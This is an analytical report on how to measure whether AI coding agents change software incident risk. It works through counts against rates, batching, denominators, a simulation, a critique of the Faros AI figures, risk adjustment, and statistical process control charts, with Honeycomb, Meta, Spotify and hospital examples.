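The size of this volume effect differs widely between companies. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) estimates from the records of 718 firms that adopting AI agents raised the number of pull requests by 23%. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and it becomes a merged change once reviewers accept it. If each change stayed as safe as before, the incidents that changes cause would also rise by about 23%. At Honeycomb, merged changes have reached about 2.5 times their old level, so by the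 same reasoning these incidents would also rise to about 2.5 times their old level.

### Why a company needs both counts and rates

In case A, the example company's change failure rate stays at 2% while its incidents double from 4 to 8 a week. The steady rate shows that deployments haven't become riskier, but it leaves out the effect on users of the extra deployments, which are also a result of adopting AI. Managers who saw only the rate would conclude that AI had made no difference, even though their users had 4 more incidents a week.

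In case B, the risk per deployment also rises to 3%, and the company has 12 incidents a week, 8 more than in the baseline period. The 200 extra deployments add 4 incidents at the old risk or 6 at the new risk. The higher risk adds 2 incidents across the original 200 deployments or 4 across all 400. No single split is correct, because some incidents happen only when volume and risk both rise. A common convention, the Shapley value, averages the two answers for each factor, which attributes 5 of the 8 extra incidents to volume and 3 to risk.

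Some of the growth in deployments may have nothing to do with AI. If the company also hired 50 engineers that year, their deployments would have caused incidents even without AI, so the rise in incidents would overstate AI's effect on users.

Counts also give the same weight to a brief glitch and a long outage, so it helps to record downtime too. Honeycomb relays figures from the software company Intercom, where total downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% while deployments doubled, so downtime per deployment fell by about two thirds.

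### Honeycomb's incident counts

Honeycomb averaged about 18.5 incidents a quarter in 2024. It had 32 in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second. A common rule treats a count as a signal if it lies more than three Poisson standard deviations from the expected value. Whether the 2026 counts are signals depends on what the analyst expects to stay constant.

| Assumed to stay at its 2024 level | Expected incidents per quarter | Limits | First quarter (32) | Second quarter (53) |
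|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents per quarter | 18.5 | 6 to 31 | Above | Above |
| Incidents per merged change | 46 | 26 to 67 | Within | Within |

Honeycomb's users almost certainly had more incidents than in 2024, but neither quarter gives clear evidence that the company's changes had become riskier.

If the two quarters had the same volume of changes and the same risk per change, each of the 85 incidents would be equally likely to fall in either quarter. A split at least as uneven as 53 to 32 would then happen about 3% of the time (p = 0.03), which is some evidence that the risk per change rose between the quarters.

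The three results are compatible. The count of 32 is about two standard deviations below the 46 expected at the old rate, and 53 is one standard deviation above it. Because the two counts lie on opposite sides of 46, the gap between them is larger than either one's distance from it. The three-standard-deviation limits are also a stricter test than the comparison between quarters. Chance alone puts a count outside those limits about once in 370 quarters, and produces a p-value of 0.03 or less about once in 33 comparisons. The gap between the quarters is about 2.3 standard deviations, so it would not exceed a three-standard-deviation limit either.

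The p-value is also sensitive to its assumptions. If incidents cluster enough to double the variance, it rises to about 0.11. The calculation also assumes that both quarters had the same number of merged changes. Honeycomb averaged 38 merges per weekday in March, 48 in April, 36 in May and 42 in June. If the second quarter had 10% more merged changes than the first, the p-value would be about 0.08.

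Honeycomb describes its volume as roughly flat between the quarters, excluding several weeks in May when it froze merges. Excluding those weeks is reasonable for judging how fast its engineers work. But if the 53 incidents include those from the freeze, the volume used to calculate the incident rate has to include those weeks too.

The result depends even more on the 2.5 multiple. That figure seems to come from merges on the busiest weekdays, which rose from about 30 to 74, but Honeycomb elsewhere puts its total throughput at roughly twice the 2025 level. With a multiple of 2, the expected count falls to 37 and the limits to 19 and 55, so the second quarter's count of 53 is only just within them. With a multiple below about 1.9, that count would exceed the upper limit and signal riskier changes.

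Honeycomb concludes that its incidents have grown about linearly with volume. The data fit that conclusion, since the two quarters together had 85 incidents and at the old rate there would have been 92 or 93. But even if the 2.5 multiple is exact, the second quarter is also compatible with anything from a 20% fall to a 60% rise in the risk per change. A company in case B, where risk rises by half, could easily have the same figures.

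### Batching

A deployment with several changes fails if any of them fails. If each change carries an independent risk r and a deployment contains n changes,

change failure rate = 1 − (1 − r)^n

Suppose the example company puts 5 changes into each deployment and each change has a 0.4% risk of causing a failure. The formula gives a change failure rate of 2.0%, the company's baseline. With 10 changes per deployment, the rate is 3.9%, although no individual change has become riskier.

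This can easily happen when a company releases on a schedule. Developers with AI merge twice as many changes, but the number of deployments stays the same, so each deployment contains twice as many changes. The table compares this with other ways of releasing the same 2,000 changes.

| | Changes per week | Deployments per week | Risk per change | Change failure rate | Incidents per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
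| Baseline | 1,000 | 200 | 0.4% | 2.0% | 4 |
| Case A | 2,000 | 400 | 0.4% | 2.0% | 8 |
| Case A, larger batches | 2,000 | 200 | 0.4% | 3.9% | 8 |
| Case B | 2,000 | 400 | 0.6% | 3.0% | 12 |
| Case B, smaller batches | 2,000 | 800 | 0.6% | 1.5% | 12 |

In case A, with larger batches, the change failure rate nearly doubles and looks worse than in case B, although each change is as safe as before. In case B, with smaller batches, the rate falls below the baseline while users have three times as many incidents. Small batches help engineers find the faulty change more quickly, but they don't make individual changes safer.

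Honeycomb deploys hourly. Its *AI Amplifies Your Existing Practices* describes 12 to 14 deployments in a working day, which carry about 70 merged changes and lead to one to three reversals. Two reversals would be about 3% of the changes but 15% of the deployments. If the schedule was the same when a busy day had 30 merges, the average deployment has grown from about 2.3 changes to 5.4. That would more than double the change failure rate even if each change were no riskier.

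### Choosing a denominator

Measuring incidents per merged change avoids the batching problem, but developers also decide how much work to put into one change, and AI affects that decision. At Meta, changes per developer rose by 51% in a year and significant lines per human-submitted change rose by 106% (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*), so each developer was producing roughly three times as many lines. If incidents per developer had doubled in that year, the rate per change would have risen by about a third and the rate per line would have fallen by about a third.

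A company might also divide incidents by completed tasks. Chen and Stratton found no statistically significant rise in the number of tasks firms completed after adopting agents, and their estimates rule out an increase above 12%. If the number of changes rises by 23% and the number of completed tasks rises by less, incidents per task will rise even if each change is as risky as before. This ratio helps a company decide whether the extra output is worth the extra failures, but it is a poor measure of whether individual changes have become riskier.

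For that purpose, merged changes are usually the best starting point. The company should also report incidents per deployment and the average number of changes per deployment, so that readers can recognise a batching effect.

When calculating incidents per change, analysts must count incidents and changes from the same set of changes. Honeycomb's newer merge figures leave out simple bots, such as those that update third-party code libraries, but these updates can also cause incidents. In *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*, Singer describes an automated library update that passed Spotify's checks and then failed in production. An analyst who counted that incident but left the update out of the total number of changes would overstate the risk of the remaining changes.

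### A simulation of volume, size and defects

*How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (Alenezi, 2026) uses a computer simulation to separate the ways AI could raise the change failure rate. Each simulated team has eight developers. Their changes vary in size, and larger ones tend to contain more defects. Reviewers and automated tests catch some defects, and a scheduled deployment then releases every waiting change. The deployment fails if any remaining defect takes effect immediately. Each run covers 52 weeks after a four-week warm-up, and Alenezi averaged 100 runs for each scenario.

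In the model, AI cuts the time to write a change by 40%, makes the change 50% larger and adds 35% more defects per line. It also makes defects harder for reviewers to spot. Alenezi compared a low-capability team, which has weaker tests, fewer reviewers and infrequent releases, with a high-capability team. When AI wrote three quarters of the changes, the change failure rate rose from 23.5% to 31.4% in the low-capability team and from 1.8% to 3.2% in the high-capability team. Failed deployments per week roughly doubled in both teams.

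To find the causes, Alenezi ran the model with every combination of six mechanisms switched on or off, then calculated each mechanism's Shapley value, using the same averaging as in case B above. The table shows the effects of the four mechanisms that affect failures most, as percentages of each team's original change failure rate.

| Source of the rise | Low-capability team | High-capability team |
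|---|---|---|
| Faster writing, hence more changes | 14.3% | 37.9% |
| Larger changes | 12.6% | 15.0% |
| More defects per line | 7.6% | 31.2% |
| Defects harder to spot in review | 1.9% | 8.1% |

Faster writing contributes most in both teams because more changes accumulate between deployments, so each deployment includes a larger batch. It does not affect the quality of any individual change.

This result depends on the assumption that developers always have more work and start the next change at once. When Alenezi instead had developers start changes at the old pace, the increase in the change failure rate shrank from 7.9 to 6.1 percentage points in the low-capability team and from 1.5 to 0.7 points in the high-capability team. Extra volume therefore accounted for about a quarter of the original increase in the low-capability team and about half in the high-capability team.

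Nobody has measured the model's AI settings directly, so Alenezi also tried 600 combinations from wide ranges. The change failure rate rose in about 97% of them, although in some combinations AI wrote fewer defects per line than people do. Volume and size can therefore easily raise the rate in such a model, but this isn't evidence that they have done so at real companies.

The simulation also shows two ways the change failure rate can mislead. In one scenario, AI agents repaired failed tests and sped up releases, but people still wrote the code. The low-capability team's rate fell from 23.5% to 16.7%, while its failed deployments fell only from 0.85 to 0.81 a week. The rate fell mostly because the team spread nearly the same number of failures over more, smaller deployments.

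Repairs also distort the change failure rate. When AI wrote the code, the low-capability team's deployments rose from 3.6 to 5.2 a week, but planned deployments stayed at 2.5. The extra deployments were all unplanned fixes, and each one counted as another deployment, which held the failure rate down. The change failure rate rose by only a third, while failed deployments per planned deployment nearly doubled, from 0.34 to 0.66. Alenezi recommends reporting planned deployments and failure intensity alongside the usual metrics.

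### The Faros figures

The most alarming published estimate comes from *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) by Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work and managing AI use. *The Acceleration Whiplash* uses two years of data from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. It found that as teams moved from low to high AI adoption, incidents per merged change rose by 242.7%, monthly incidents by 57.9% and merged changes per developer by 16.2%.

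These figures are hard to reconcile. If incidents rise by 57.9% and merged changes by 16.2%, incidents per change should rise by 1.579 / 1.162, or about 36%. For incidents per change to rise by 242.7% with 57.9% more incidents, merged changes would have to fall by more than half. Since each developer merged more changes, the number of developers would have to fall by about 60%.

The three figures may come from different groups of companies. Faros AI included any metric with data from at least six companies, so the companies that supplied incident data may not be the ones that supplied merge data. The averaging may also matter, because Faros calculated a percentage change for each team. Suppose two teams each begin with 100 merged changes and 10 incidents a month.

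| | Changes after | Incidents after | Incidents per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 200 | 16 | Down 20% |
| Team 2 | 32 | 16 | Up 400% |
| Both teams together | 232 | 32 | Up 38% |

Together, the teams have 16% more merged changes and 60% more incidents, close to the Faros figures. That is 38% more incidents per change. Averaging each team's percentage change in incidents per change gives +190%, because one team that merged far fewer changes dominates the average. Both calculations are correct, but the pooled 38% describes the risk of a typical change much better.

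Faros AI takes the 242.7% to mean that a merged change is now more than three times as likely to cause an incident. It also writes that incidents have tripled, which contradicts its own figure for monthly incidents. Until Faros explains the discrepancy, 36% is the safer reading of its data, though that reading relies on the number of developers having stayed about the same.

Another problem is that Faros compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI adoption with its two quarters of highest adoption. Adoption has grown quickly, so the low quarters will mostly be early ones and the high quarters late ones. The comparison therefore includes the effects of everything else that changed over those two years, such as growth in customers, older systems becoming more complex and better recording of incidents. Comparing each team with itself removes fixed differences between teams, but not trends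 that would have happened without AI.

Faros also reported only metrics with a statistically significant relationship to AI use. This tends to exaggerate effects, because a modest real effect is more likely to reach significance in a sample where chance has enlarged it. Its estimate of the increase in merged changes per developer with high AI adoption also fell from 98% in the 2025 report to 16.2% in the 2026 report. The two reports used different samples, so the drop isn't a trend, but it shows how much the results depend on which companies are included.

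Larger changes and batched deployments could account for part of the rise in incidents. The average merged change grew by 51.3%. In the roughly one-tenth of the dataset that has deployment records, deployments fell by about 11%, so each one probably carried more changes. Incidents per line fell by about 10% if incidents per change rose by 36%, but more than doubled if incidents per change rose by 242.7%. Faros AI says it plans to examine whether the increase persists after adjusting for the size of changes.

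### Adjusting for size and service risk

Some changes are far riskier than others, so the average risk can change when the mix of work changes. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 2 in 1,000 changes at a large technology company cause outages. A model that scores each change from 0 to 1 can place more than 40% of the outages in the riskiest tenth of changes. The average risk is then at least 0.8% in that tenth and at most 0.13% in the rest, so changes in the riskiest tenth are at least six times as likely to cause an outage.

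Comparisons between AI and human code can be badly wrong if they ignore how risky the changes are. Meta lets an automated system review and merge some changes, and Adams and colleagues report that these cause production incidents at one fiftieth the rate of other changes. But the system accepts only changes that pass a risk model and several other safety checks, so they should cause few incidents whoever reviews them. Honeycomb makes the same point about Intercom, where engineers reversed 0.53% of AI-written changes to server code and 5.39% of human-written ones. The human rate may be higher because AI takes the easier work and leaves the harder work to people.

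*Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) found that 11.3% of pull requests by AI agents and 21.2% of those by people contained potential breaking changes, which may stop other code from working. These rates are unadjusted, and agents and people may have worked on different tasks, so the difference doesn't show that an agent would have been safer on the same task.

A company can adjust for the mix of work by adding up predicted risks:

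1. Using only the baseline period, it fits a model that predicts each change's chance of causing an incident from features such as its size, its complexity and the service it affects. A common choice is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability.
2. It checks the predictions on baseline weeks that it kept out of the fitting. Among changes with a predicted risk of about 1%, roughly 1% should have caused incidents.
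3. It then freezes the model and applies it to every new change.
4. Each week, it adds up the predictions to get the expected number of incidents and divides the actual number by this total.

A ratio of actual to expected incidents of 1 means changes fail as often as similar changes did before AI. Suppose the example company's 1,000 weekly changes in the baseline period consist of 900 routine changes, each with a 0.2% risk of causing an incident, and 100 changes to its payment system, each with a 2.2% risk. The expected number of incidents is 1.8 + 2.2 = 4. In case B, there are 1,700 routine changes and 300 payment changes, so the expected number is 3.4 + 6.6 = 10. The company actually has 12 incidents, so the ratio is 1.2.

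Incidents have tripled since the baseline period. The increase in deployments accounts for a factor of 2, the shift towards payment work for a factor of 1.25, and higher risk among similar changes for the remaining factor of 1.2. Without adjusting for the shift to payment work, AI would seem to have made each change 50% riskier, but the risk of comparable changes rose by 20%.

Freezing the model is essential because a model that keeps learning from recent incidents will start to predict the higher rate, and the ratio will drift back towards 1 while reliability stays worse. Meta's developers value being able to recalibrate their risk scores as conditions change, which makes sense for deciding which changes to block today.

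How well a model predicts risky changes also depends on which features it uses. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) tested models at Amazon's Prime Video, using 149 changes that had caused incidents and 2,831 that had not. Each model's score is its F1, which combines the share of risky changes it catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect model. A model with only measures of code structure, such as complexity, scored 0.81. One with only measures of the amount changed, such as lines added and deleted, scored 0.57. Removing the measures of amount from the full model made almost no difference.

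If this holds elsewhere, dividing by lines of code is a poor way to adjust for risk, and adjusting the Faros figures for size alone may not be very informative. The simulation's assumption that defects grow in proportion to size would also be less plausible. But the Prime Video study covers one company and few incidents, and a factor can have a real effect yet add little to a prediction if other measures already reflect it.

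Adjusting for too much can hide the effect of AI. The company's needs mostly determine which service a change affects, so adjusting for service is usually safe. Adjusting for size is less safe, because AI may be the reason changes have grown. If AI makes changes larger, and larger changes fail more often, adjusting for size removes a real effect of AI, just as adjusting for volume does. The company should calculate the ratio with and without size in the model. If the rise disappears only when size is included, making changes smaller may solve the problem.

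### Whether incidents rise in proportion to volume

Every rate in this comparison assumes that twice as many changes would cause twice as many incidents if nothing else changed. A company can check this with data from before it adopted AI, when its volume still varied between busy and quiet weeks. It fits the equation

expected incidents = a × (changes)^b

where a and b are constants. If b is 1, incidents are proportional to volume. If b is 0.8, doubling the number of changes multiplies incidents by only 1.74, and the rate per change falls by 13% without any improvement in the code.

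Honeycomb's quarterly figures imply that b was about 0.6 in the first quarter of 2026 and 1.15 in the second. The 95% intervals are roughly 0.15 to 1.05 and 0.75 to 1.55, so both include 1, along with values that would lead to very different conclusions. Two quarters are far too few to determine b. These estimates also use data from after adoption, so a higher b could equally mean that AI made changes riskier.

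Weekly data from the baseline period avoid that problem but have others. Weeks with few deployments often fall in holidays, when fewer customers are there to notice a fault. A change may also cause an incident a week after its release. Finally, the company has to extrapolate. If volume varied by 20% before AI, the data are weak evidence of what happens when it doubles.

Incidents with outside causes, such as power cuts, push b below 1 because their number doesn't grow with the number of changes. Suppose 5 of Honeycomb's 18.5 quarterly incidents in 2024 had such causes. With 2.5 times as many changes, the expected number would be 5 + 13.5 × 2.5, or about 39, instead of 46. When calculating incidents per change, the company should count only incidents that began with a change.

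Overloaded reviewers can push b above 1. Adams and colleagues report that the share of changes at Meta reviewed within 24 hours has been falling, and Faros AI found that 31.3% more changes were merged without any review. If hurried reviewers miss more faults, a higher volume of changes makes each change riskier, even if AI writes code as well as people do, and dividing by volume does not remove this effect.

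Spotify's experience shows that AI can also harm reliability without affecting a company's own code. When a region of its network fails, Spotify moves the traffic to another region, which is called a failover. Singer, who leads technology and platforms there, writes that demand for AI has used up much of the industry's spare computing capacity, so this year users noticed failovers that would previously have caused little trouble. Including such incidents in a rate of incidents per change would make Spotify's code look riskier, even though the capacity shortage was to blame.

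Singer argues that AI-assisted code isn't inherently worse and that Spotify's quality controls have to keep up with a faster pace of change. The individual failures he describes can't test that claim. Testing it would require incident rates from before and after monthly changes doubled. Even those rates might miss one problem he mentions in the mobile app, where small faults can accumulate over many releases that each look healthy. Because no single deployment fails, the change failure rate stays the same while the app gets worse. To detect this, a company also has to measure what users experience, such as crashes per hour of use.

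## Control charts for incident counts and rates

Once a company has decided what to count and what to divide it by, it has to judge every week whether the latest figure is unusual. The standard tool is the control chart, a graph of a measure over time with lines that mark how far the measure normally strays from its average. The American physicist Walter Shewhart devised it in the 1920s while working on the quality of telephone equipment.

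Shewhart separated routine variation, which comes from the many small influences always present in a process, from variation with a specific cause that someone could find. Statisticians call these common-cause and special-cause variation. Mohammed's *Statistical Process Control* stresses that they need different remedies. The example company averages 4 incidents a week in its baseline period, so a week with 7 is routine. Engineers who investigate that week will probably find something to fix, but fixing it won't make such weeks much rarer. To do that, the company would have to change how it tests or reviews all its deployments. A week with 15 incidents very likely has a specific cause, so it is worth investigating.

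### Charting counts

A chart of the number of incidents per week is called a c-chart. To build one, the company takes these steps:

1. It chooses a baseline period, here the 52 weeks before it adopted agents, and checks it for trends and for weeks with a known special cause.
2. It draws a centre line at the baseline average, c̄.
3. It draws control limits three standard deviations above and below the centre line. For Poisson counts, these are c̄ ± 3√c̄.
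4. It freezes all three lines and plots each new week against them.

The company's limits are 4 ± 6, or −2 and 10. A count can't be negative, so the chart has no lower limit, and it signals at 11 or more incidents. If the rate has not changed, 0.28% of weeks will have that many, so the false-alarm interval is about 350 weeks, or nearly seven years.

The upper limit is conventionally set three standard deviations above the mean, but Poisson counts with a small mean are skewed, so they exceed it more often than normally distributed data would. With a mean of 0.8, they do so 0.9% of the time instead of the intended 0.1%, according to *Univariate and Multivariate Control Charts*, part of a handbook from the US standards agency NIST. NIST advises a mean of at least 5, slightly above the company's 4. For small counts, it is safer to calculate the probability of each count with the Poisson formula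 and set the limit from those probabilities.

The chart also has no lower limit when the mean is below 9, so no single good week can signal an improvement. The company could instead chart four-week totals, which average 16 and have a lower limit of 4, but it would then get a new point only every four weeks.

In case A, deployments double, each one stays as safe as before, and the mean rises to 8 incidents a week. The c-chart then signals in about 18% of weeks. These alarms correctly show that users are experiencing more failures, but they are all false alarms if the chart is meant to detect riskier deployments.

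### Charting rates

To test the risk per deployment, the company needs a u-chart, which plots incidents divided by exposure. The centre line is the total number of incidents in the baseline period divided by the total number of deployments:

ū = 208 / 10,400 = 0.02

The limits for week i, which has nᵢ deployments, are

ū ± 3√(ū / nᵢ)

as NCSS's *U Charts*, the documentation for a statistics program, sets out. Because nᵢ is in the formula, the limits move from week to week. They are wide in a quiet holiday week, when a single incident changes the rate a lot, and narrower in a busy one.

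| Deployments in the week | Expected incidents | Upper limit, as a rate | Signals at | False-alarm interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 6.2% | 7 incidents | 220 weeks |
| 200 | 4 | 5.0% | 11 incidents | 350 weeks |
| 400 | 8 | 4.1% | 17 incidents | 270 weeks |

The upper limit on the number of incidents is always the expected number plus three times its square root. The company can therefore use the same method with merged changes as the exposure, or with an expected number that it has adjusted for the mix of work.

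At 400 deployments a week, the u-chart gives a false alarm in case A about once every 270 weeks, compared with once every five or six weeks for the c-chart. But it is slow to detect the real decline in reliability in case B. With a mean of 12 incidents a week, the count has only a 10% chance each week of reaching the 17 needed for a signal, so detection takes about 10 weeks on average. By then, the company has had about 40 more incidents than it would have had at the old risk. There is a 12% chance that the chart still hasn't signaled after 20 weeks.

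The delay is long because the rise from 8 to 12 is only 1.4 standard deviations. For normally distributed data, NIST calculates that a chart with limits at three standard deviations takes an average of 2 points to detect a shift of three standard deviations, 6 to detect a shift of two and 44 to detect a shift of one. Cumulative charts, which combine evidence from successive weeks, detect small shifts faster.

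### Run rules

An analyst can also get earlier signals by looking for patterns among several points. The best-known patterns are the Western Electric rules, which date from 1956. They treat any of the following as a signal:

- one point beyond three standard deviations
- two out of three successive points beyond two standard deviations, on the same side
- four out of five successive points beyond one standard deviation, on the same side
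- eight successive points on the same side of the centre line

Every extra rule adds false alarms. NIST reports that using all four rules shortens the average interval between false alarms from 371 points to about 92. On a weekly chart, that is one every 21 months instead of every seven years. The table shows what the example company would gain and lose by adding one rule to its u-chart at 400 deployments a week, if it looks only for increases.

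| Rules in use | False-alarm interval, case A | Mean detection delay, case B |
|---|---|---|
| One point above the limit | 270 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Also eight successive points above the centre line | 240 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Also two out of three above two standard deviations | 180 weeks | 6 weeks |

Each of the last two rows adds one rule to the first row alone. Both additions look worthwhile for a company with a single chart. The eight-point rule adds about one false alarm every 40 years, and the two-out-of-three rule adds about one every 10. Each false alarm takes up a few days of some engineers' time, while a two-week delay in case B means 8 more incidents.

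*Sense and sensibility* (Anhøj and Wentzel-Larsen, 2018) tested combinations of control chart rules on 60,000 simulated series. In series of 10 points, a point outside the three-standard-deviation limits was 28 times as likely when the mean had shifted by two standard deviations as when it had not. With more rules or longer series, false alarms became more likely, so a signal was weaker evidence of a shift.

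A run chart, which has a median line and no control limits, is the recommended starting point. With 24 points, a run of more than 8 successive points on one side of the median, or fewer than 8 crossings of it, suggests a shift. These tests don't assume that counts follow a Poisson distribution, so they are useful when a company doesn't yet know how much its counts normally vary. However, they are poor at detecting brief spikes.

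Another popular rule treats six points in a row, all rising or all falling, as a signal. *Run Charts Revisited* (Anhøj and Olesen, 2014) found this rule "virtually useless" for detecting steady drift in simulations, because chance variation between neighbouring points usually breaks the sequence. The rule may therefore miss a gradual decline in reliability, such as one that occurs as developers slowly hand more work to agents. A company should choose its rules before looking at the data from after adoption, because someone with enough rules to choose from can find a pattern in almost any chart.

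### Overdispersion and Laney's correction

All these limits assume Poisson variation, but real incident counts usually vary more. The problem gets worse as exposure grows. A u-chart's limits narrow in proportion to the square root of the number of deployments, which is correct only if the underlying risk is constant. That risk varies a little from week to week, depending on what a company is releasing, and extra deployments do not average this variation away.

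Suppose a company's average risk of failure is 2% per deployment, and the true risk varies between weeks with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. At 200 deployments a week, the Poisson standard deviation is 1 point and the total standard deviation is 1.08 points, so the variation in risk hardly matters. Now suppose the company instead charts 20,000 agent actions a week with the same risk. The Poisson standard deviation is 0.1 points, which puts the control limits at 1.7% and 2.3%. But the total standard deviation is 0.41 points, so nearly half of all weeks fall outside the limits even when nothing unusual has happened.

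Laney's correction measures the actual variation and widens the limits to match. *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* sets out the version for proportions, and the one for rates works the same way. The analyst first converts each baseline week into a z-score, the number of Poisson standard deviations between that week's rate and the centre line. Here are six of the example company's baseline weeks, each with 200 deployments, if its incidents were overdispersed:

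| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 2 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| z-score | −1.0 | −0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.5 | 0.0 |
| Change from previous week, ignoring sign | | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The average change is 1.6. For purely Poisson data it would be about 1.128, so the analyst divides by that figure and gets σ_z = 1.6 / 1.128 = 1.42. The corrected limits are

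ū ± 3 × σ_z × √(ū / nᵢ)

At 400 deployments, the upper limit rises from 16.5 incidents to just over 20, so the chart signals at 21 or more. A real analysis would use all 52 weeks, because six weeks are far too few to estimate σ_z.

Laney's correction is worth having, but it slows detection. A σ_z of 1.42 means the variance is about twice what a Poisson distribution would give. If the company's counts follow a negative binomial distribution, a common model for overdispersed data, the uncorrected chart gives a false alarm about every 31 weeks in case A. The correction lengthens that interval to about 160 weeks, but raises the mean detection delay in case B from 6 weeks to 18.

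Freezing σ_z is also less straightforward than freezing the centre line. If the extra variation comes from incidents that trigger other incidents, σ_z should stay about the same when deployments double. If it comes from changes in the weekly risk, σ_z will grow, in this example from 1.42 to about 1.7. The company can re-estimate σ_z after adoption while keeping ū frozen. A single jump in the rate barely alters the estimate because it affects only one week-to-week change, although a higher rate adds some variation of its own.

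Published health data suggest that overdispersion is common. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* compared 41 institutions using national audit data and found a variance more than four times what chance would produce. Several institutions looked like outliers before correction, but afterward only one performed badly enough to trigger an alert. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’* found overdispersion in Dutch intensive care units in every year from 2013 to 2023. Both papers compare institutions with one another, so their figures do not indicate how much one software company's incidents vary over time. *Closing the Fluid Gap*, a project on the use of intravenous fluids in three hospitals, is closer to the company's situation. Its analysts tested for overdispersion, found it, and switched to a Laney chart.

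The I′-chart, a newer option, estimates the normal spread entirely from changes between neighbouring points and adjusts for exposure. In *The I′-chart* (Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed, 2026), its limits matched those of Laney's charts on counts and proportions. The paper also illustrates why exposure matters with data from a Danish diabetes clinic. The clinic's average blood sugar reading for April 2020 was above the upper limit on a chart that ignored the number of patients. Few patients came that month because of the Covid-19 lockdown, and the reading was within the limits once they accounted for this.

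### Rare and severe incidents

Suppose one in every 2,000 of the example company's deployments causes a complete failure of its checkout page. At 400 deployments a week, that is one failure every five weeks, so a weekly chart would be mostly zeros. Analysts chart the gaps between rare events instead. A g-chart plots the number of deployments between successive incidents, and a t-chart plots the time between them. Shorter gaps mean incidents are becoming more frequent. The g-chart is the right one for judging the risk per deployment, because in case A, where deployments double, the gaps in days would halve while the gaps in deployments stayed the same.

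The usual limits, set three standard deviations from the mean, do not work for the number of deployments between incidents. When each deployment carries the same small risk, the standard deviation of these gaps is about equal to their mean, so the lower limit is negative and the chart can never signal that the gaps have become shorter. Some analysts transform the data to bring them closer to a normal distribution, but *Control charts applicable when the fraction nonconforming is small* found that one common transformation protects poorly against worsening quality and another causes too many false alarms. It is simpler to calculate the limit from the probability that a gap is L deployments or fewer, which is 1 − (1 − p)^L for a risk p.

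The company also has to reconsider how many false alarms it will accept. An ordinary chart allows one in 370 points. Here each point is a checkout failure, so that rate would mean one false alarm every 35 years, and the chart would miss almost every real increase in risk. If the company accepts a false alarm every two and a half years, it can treat any gap of 78 deployments or fewer between failures as a signal. If the risk then tripled, the chart would take an average of 9 failures to signal, or about 15 weeks.

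*Synthetic-Type Control Charts for Time-Between-Events Monitoring* explains that waiting for several events before each test makes the chart more sensitive. If the company adds up the gaps between incidents in groups of three, each total averages 6,000 deployments, and a limit of about 2,350 keeps the false-alarm interval the same. The detection delay falls to about 7 weeks if the risk triples, but it is still around nine months if the risk rises only by half, as in case B.

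A gap chart needs a long baseline. The *SQUIRE (Standards for QUality Improvement Reporting Excellence) guidelines* reproduce the example of an intensive care unit that charted the days between catheter infections, with a baseline of 39 infections over nearly three years. *How to display results for rare events* (Walberg and Brustad, 2019) describes Norwegian hospitals that chart the number of operations between serious infections and base the expected gap on 30 observations. The example company would have had about 5 checkout failures in its 52-week baseline, which is too few to set a reliable limit, so it would have to search its older records for more.

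### Common errors

The most damaging mistake is to recalculate the limits after adoption. NIST advises changing them only for a compelling reason, such as a major change to the process, and adopting AI agents could easily seem like such a change. If the company in case B recalculates from its first half-year with agents, the centre line moves to 3%, and a risk 50% higher than before becomes the baseline.

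Software that always calculates the limits from the latest 52 weeks has a similar effect. After 26 weeks of case B, the centre line has risen to about 2.7% and the chart signals only at 21 incidents. At that limit, the mean delay would be about 86 weeks, and it would keep growing as more of the new weeks entered the average. A company can recalculate the limits on its everyday chart as often as it likes, provided it keeps a second chart with the original limits.

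A short baseline can also put the control limits in the wrong place. NIST cites Shewhart's rule of at least 25 samples, and Anhøj and colleagues consider limits less reliable with fewer than about 20 to 25 points. With eight baseline weeks, the example company could easily estimate its average 0.7 incidents too low or too high. An estimate that low would make the u-chart give a false alarm about every 58 weeks in case A, and one that high would lengthen the mean delay in case B to 27 weeks. Even with 52 baseline weeks, an equally likely error could shorten the time between false alarms to about 120 weeks or lengthen the delay to 16 weeks.

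A single chart for all severities can hide a serious decline. If checkout failures triple from 0.2 to 0.6 a week, total incidents rise only from 8 to 8.4, which the u-chart could take years to detect. Such a chart can also raise unimportant alarms when a new monitoring tool starts to find trivial faults. Severe incidents need their own chart, even though it will be slow to detect changes.

Large companies often chart every team or service separately. If each of 100 charts has a 0.3% chance of a false alarm in a week, the company will get a false alarm about every three weeks. Someone who looks only at the alarms can mistake them for evidence that AI is harming one team after another.

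Stricter limits reduce false alarms but greatly delay detection. If every team were as large as the example company, each chart would have to signal at 22 incidents instead of 17 to keep the interval between false alarms across all 100 charts at around 300 weeks. With that limit, the chart for a team in case B would take more than three years on average to detect the decline. It is usually better to keep the ordinary limits and treat an alarm on a single team's chart as a reason to look at that team's recent incidents. A chart of the combined data, adjusted for differences in risk between services, is much more sensitive for detecting whether AI has made the company as a whole less reliable.

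### How well the charts have worked in hospitals

The most rigorous tests of these charts come from hospitals, which also need to detect changes in the rates of infrequent failures. Baker, Haridy and colleagues applied Shewhart charts to 10 past outbreaks of infections after surgery (*Performance of statistical process control methods for regional surgical site infection surveillance*, 2018). The charts detected 8 of them, a median of 22 months earlier than the hospitals' usual methods, and gave few false alarms in data from other hospitals.

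The 22 months probably overstate the benefit, because the charts also signalled a median of 12 months before the outbreaks began. A chart can't detect an outbreak before it starts, so some outbreaks may have started earlier than the investigators thought, or some of the early signals may have been chance. Baker's later paper, *Use of Dual Statistical Process Control Charts for Early Detection*, reported that an improved pair of charts detected all 30 outbreaks in a larger set, but listed estimated onset dates and possible false alarms as limitations.

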